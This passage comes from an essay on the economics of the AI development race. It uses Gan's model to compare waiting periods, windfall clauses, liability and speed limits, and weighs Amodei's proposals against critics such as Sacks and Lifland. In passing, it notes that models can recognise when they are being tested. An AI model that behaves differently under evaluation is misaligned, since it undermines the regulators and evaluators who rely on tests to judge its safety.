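| Who waits | Change in the waiting firm's expected value | Change in each rival's expected value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | −1% | +14% to +20% | 72% to 73% |
| All three firms | +30% to +43% | n/a | 64% to 67% |

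A firm that waits alone loses little in the model. Waiting lowers its chance of winning the prize and delays the payment, which would cost it 9% to 13%, but it also makes the firm's own system less likely to destroy its business, and this nearly offsets the loss. This holds only for short delays and for a firm that believes the danger is as high as 75%. A firm that saw no danger would lose the full 9% to 13%. The model therefore helps explain how a company that worries about catastrophe could wait briefly on its own, though it would still much prefer that everyone wait.

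A common wait would leave the risk above 60%, so it is a modest measure by Gan's standards. Lifland supports it but wants a longer one. He also wants to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research, which is the closest real proposal to Gan's common rule. Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Regulators might find it easier to count chips than to judge safety, especially when models can recognise a test. But a developer could try to pass off capability research as safety work or customer service, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for.

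### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked Amodei's ideas since the summer. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks warned in August that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt them. He also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Axios reported that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

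Fortune's columnist replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. That shows an industry can survive regulation, but restaurants aren't competing for a single prize. In an AI race, if officials approved one company's model in a week and its rival's in three months, the order of approval would help decide who won. A waiting period of fixed length avoids this problem, but Amodei's power to block dangerous models does not.

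Anthropic's commercial position gives critics grounds for suspicion. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic made its June appeal days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, and he favours regulation. But he observes that Anthropic was winning that race in September, and he doubts that the AI industry should police itself.

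A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, so the charge of regulatory capture has to be assessed separately for each proposal. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a smaller developer nearly as much as a large one, so they favour companies the size of Anthropic. The effect of the waiting period depends on which models it covers. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, the leader has to wait while its followers use their own new models immediately, and the gap narrows. If it covers every frontier model, developers keep their relative positions, which benefits the leader.

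Competition law is a more practical obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A slowdown would make customers wait longer for better products. Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that customers would gain enough from safety to make up for the wait.

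Gan suggests that the law could treat agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. US authorities already judge some joint research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei expects some useful kinds of coordination to need government support, and has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A speed limit passed by Congress would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement.

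But Congress can't bind Chinese developers. If only American firms slowed down, they would be like the restrained firm in Gan's table, and the rest of the world would be free to respond. How serious this is depends on the size of the American lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead would last. Both can be right, because a one-year lead could leave time for a 90-day wait but not for a decade of research.

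Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume at the slowest pace that kept them ahead. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on it. Chinese officials could reasonably see a slowdown on those terms as a way to preserve the American lead, so the export controls may make coordination harder. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

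Other critics doubt that companies with so much money at stake can slow down. Fortune describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. In Gan's model, large investments do not prevent a common rule, because the rule makes every firm more valuable. But the model leaves out the bills that companies must pay in the meantime. A company that has borrowed to build data centres needs revenue long before any prize arrives, and a publicly traded company, as Anthropic has been since November, has to explain the delay to its shareholders.

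Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But support in Congress may grow. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions.

### Changing what firms stand to gain

Governments could also let developers set their own pace but change what they gain or lose by hurrying. These policies can be compared using Gan's hurdle, the reduction in danger that a month's delay must bring for a racing firm to accept it. The figures for sharing the prize are calculated here from Gan's formulas.

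| Policy | Hurdle | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every firm doubles its safety research, from 5% to 10% of its computing power | 8.3% | 17 months | 68% |
| The winner gives half the prize to the public | 5.8% | 25 months | 59% |
| The winner splits half the prize equally among all three firms | 4.5% | 29 months | 49% |
| Each firm pays for all the harm its research does to the other firms | 2.8% | 37 months | 33% |
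| The three firms split the whole prize equally | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed limit binds every firm | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Safety subsidies work mainly through the second row. They fund more safety research but leave the hurdle unchanged, so firms race slightly faster, which offsets some of the benefit. The 2023 paper *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* found that subsidizing one well-chosen developer could work much better, while cheaper computing for everyone could make the race more dangerous.

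Liability raises the cost of causing harm. The row in the table includes only harm to other developers, and a firm that also had to pay for harm to the public would slow down further. Actual liability wouldn't cover all of that harm, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside regulation, so that a careless company could still be sued even if it complied with a safety statute. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

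A windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits, reduces the reward for winning. Suppose each firm's ordinary business is worth 100 and winning the race adds 300. Without a clause, the loser ends up with 100 and the winner with 400.

If the winner must give 150 to the public, it keeps 250, which is 150 more than the 100 each loser has. If it must instead split the 150 equally among all three firms, including itself, the winner has 300 and each loser has 150. The gap is still 150, but each firm's expected payoff is higher, so a small improvement in its odds of winning raises that payoff by a smaller proportion. Sharing with rivals therefore slows the race more than giving the same sum to the public.

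Equal firms would gain if the winner gave up half the prize, whether to the public or to its rivals. Giving it to the public would still raise each firm's expected value by about a fifth, because the slower race would make its business more likely to survive. Sharing it with rivals would roughly double each firm's expected value.

A windfall clause is harder to agree on when one developer is ahead. In Gan's model, a firm with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize of 300, so it can expect 165. If the winner had to split half the prize equally among the three firms, the leader could expect about 133. At any given level of risk, the clause would lower the leader's expected winnings by 32, and the leader would accept that only if it thought the slower race would make up for the loss. Companies would therefore find a windfall clause easiest to sign when nobody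 knew who was ahead, and that moment has probably passed.

Courts may also have trouble making the winner share anything if it gains a lead that no rival can challenge. A clause can't easily divide rewards other than money, such as influence over governments or the satisfaction of having built AGI first, so firms that race mainly for those rewards would keep racing.

The merits of each policy in the table depend on how dangerous AI is, and regulators have to act before they know. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), using a model in which society learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that gradual adoption is best, and that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all the harm. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to what the technology can do, faster progress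 is a reason for slower adoption.

Amodei's waiting period fits this reasoning fairly well, since an agency could lengthen it if the evidence got worse. But gradual adoption limits how widely people use a technology that already exists. Part of the danger in Gan's model comes from training a stronger system, and a regulator who waited to learn about that risk from experience might learn about it too late.
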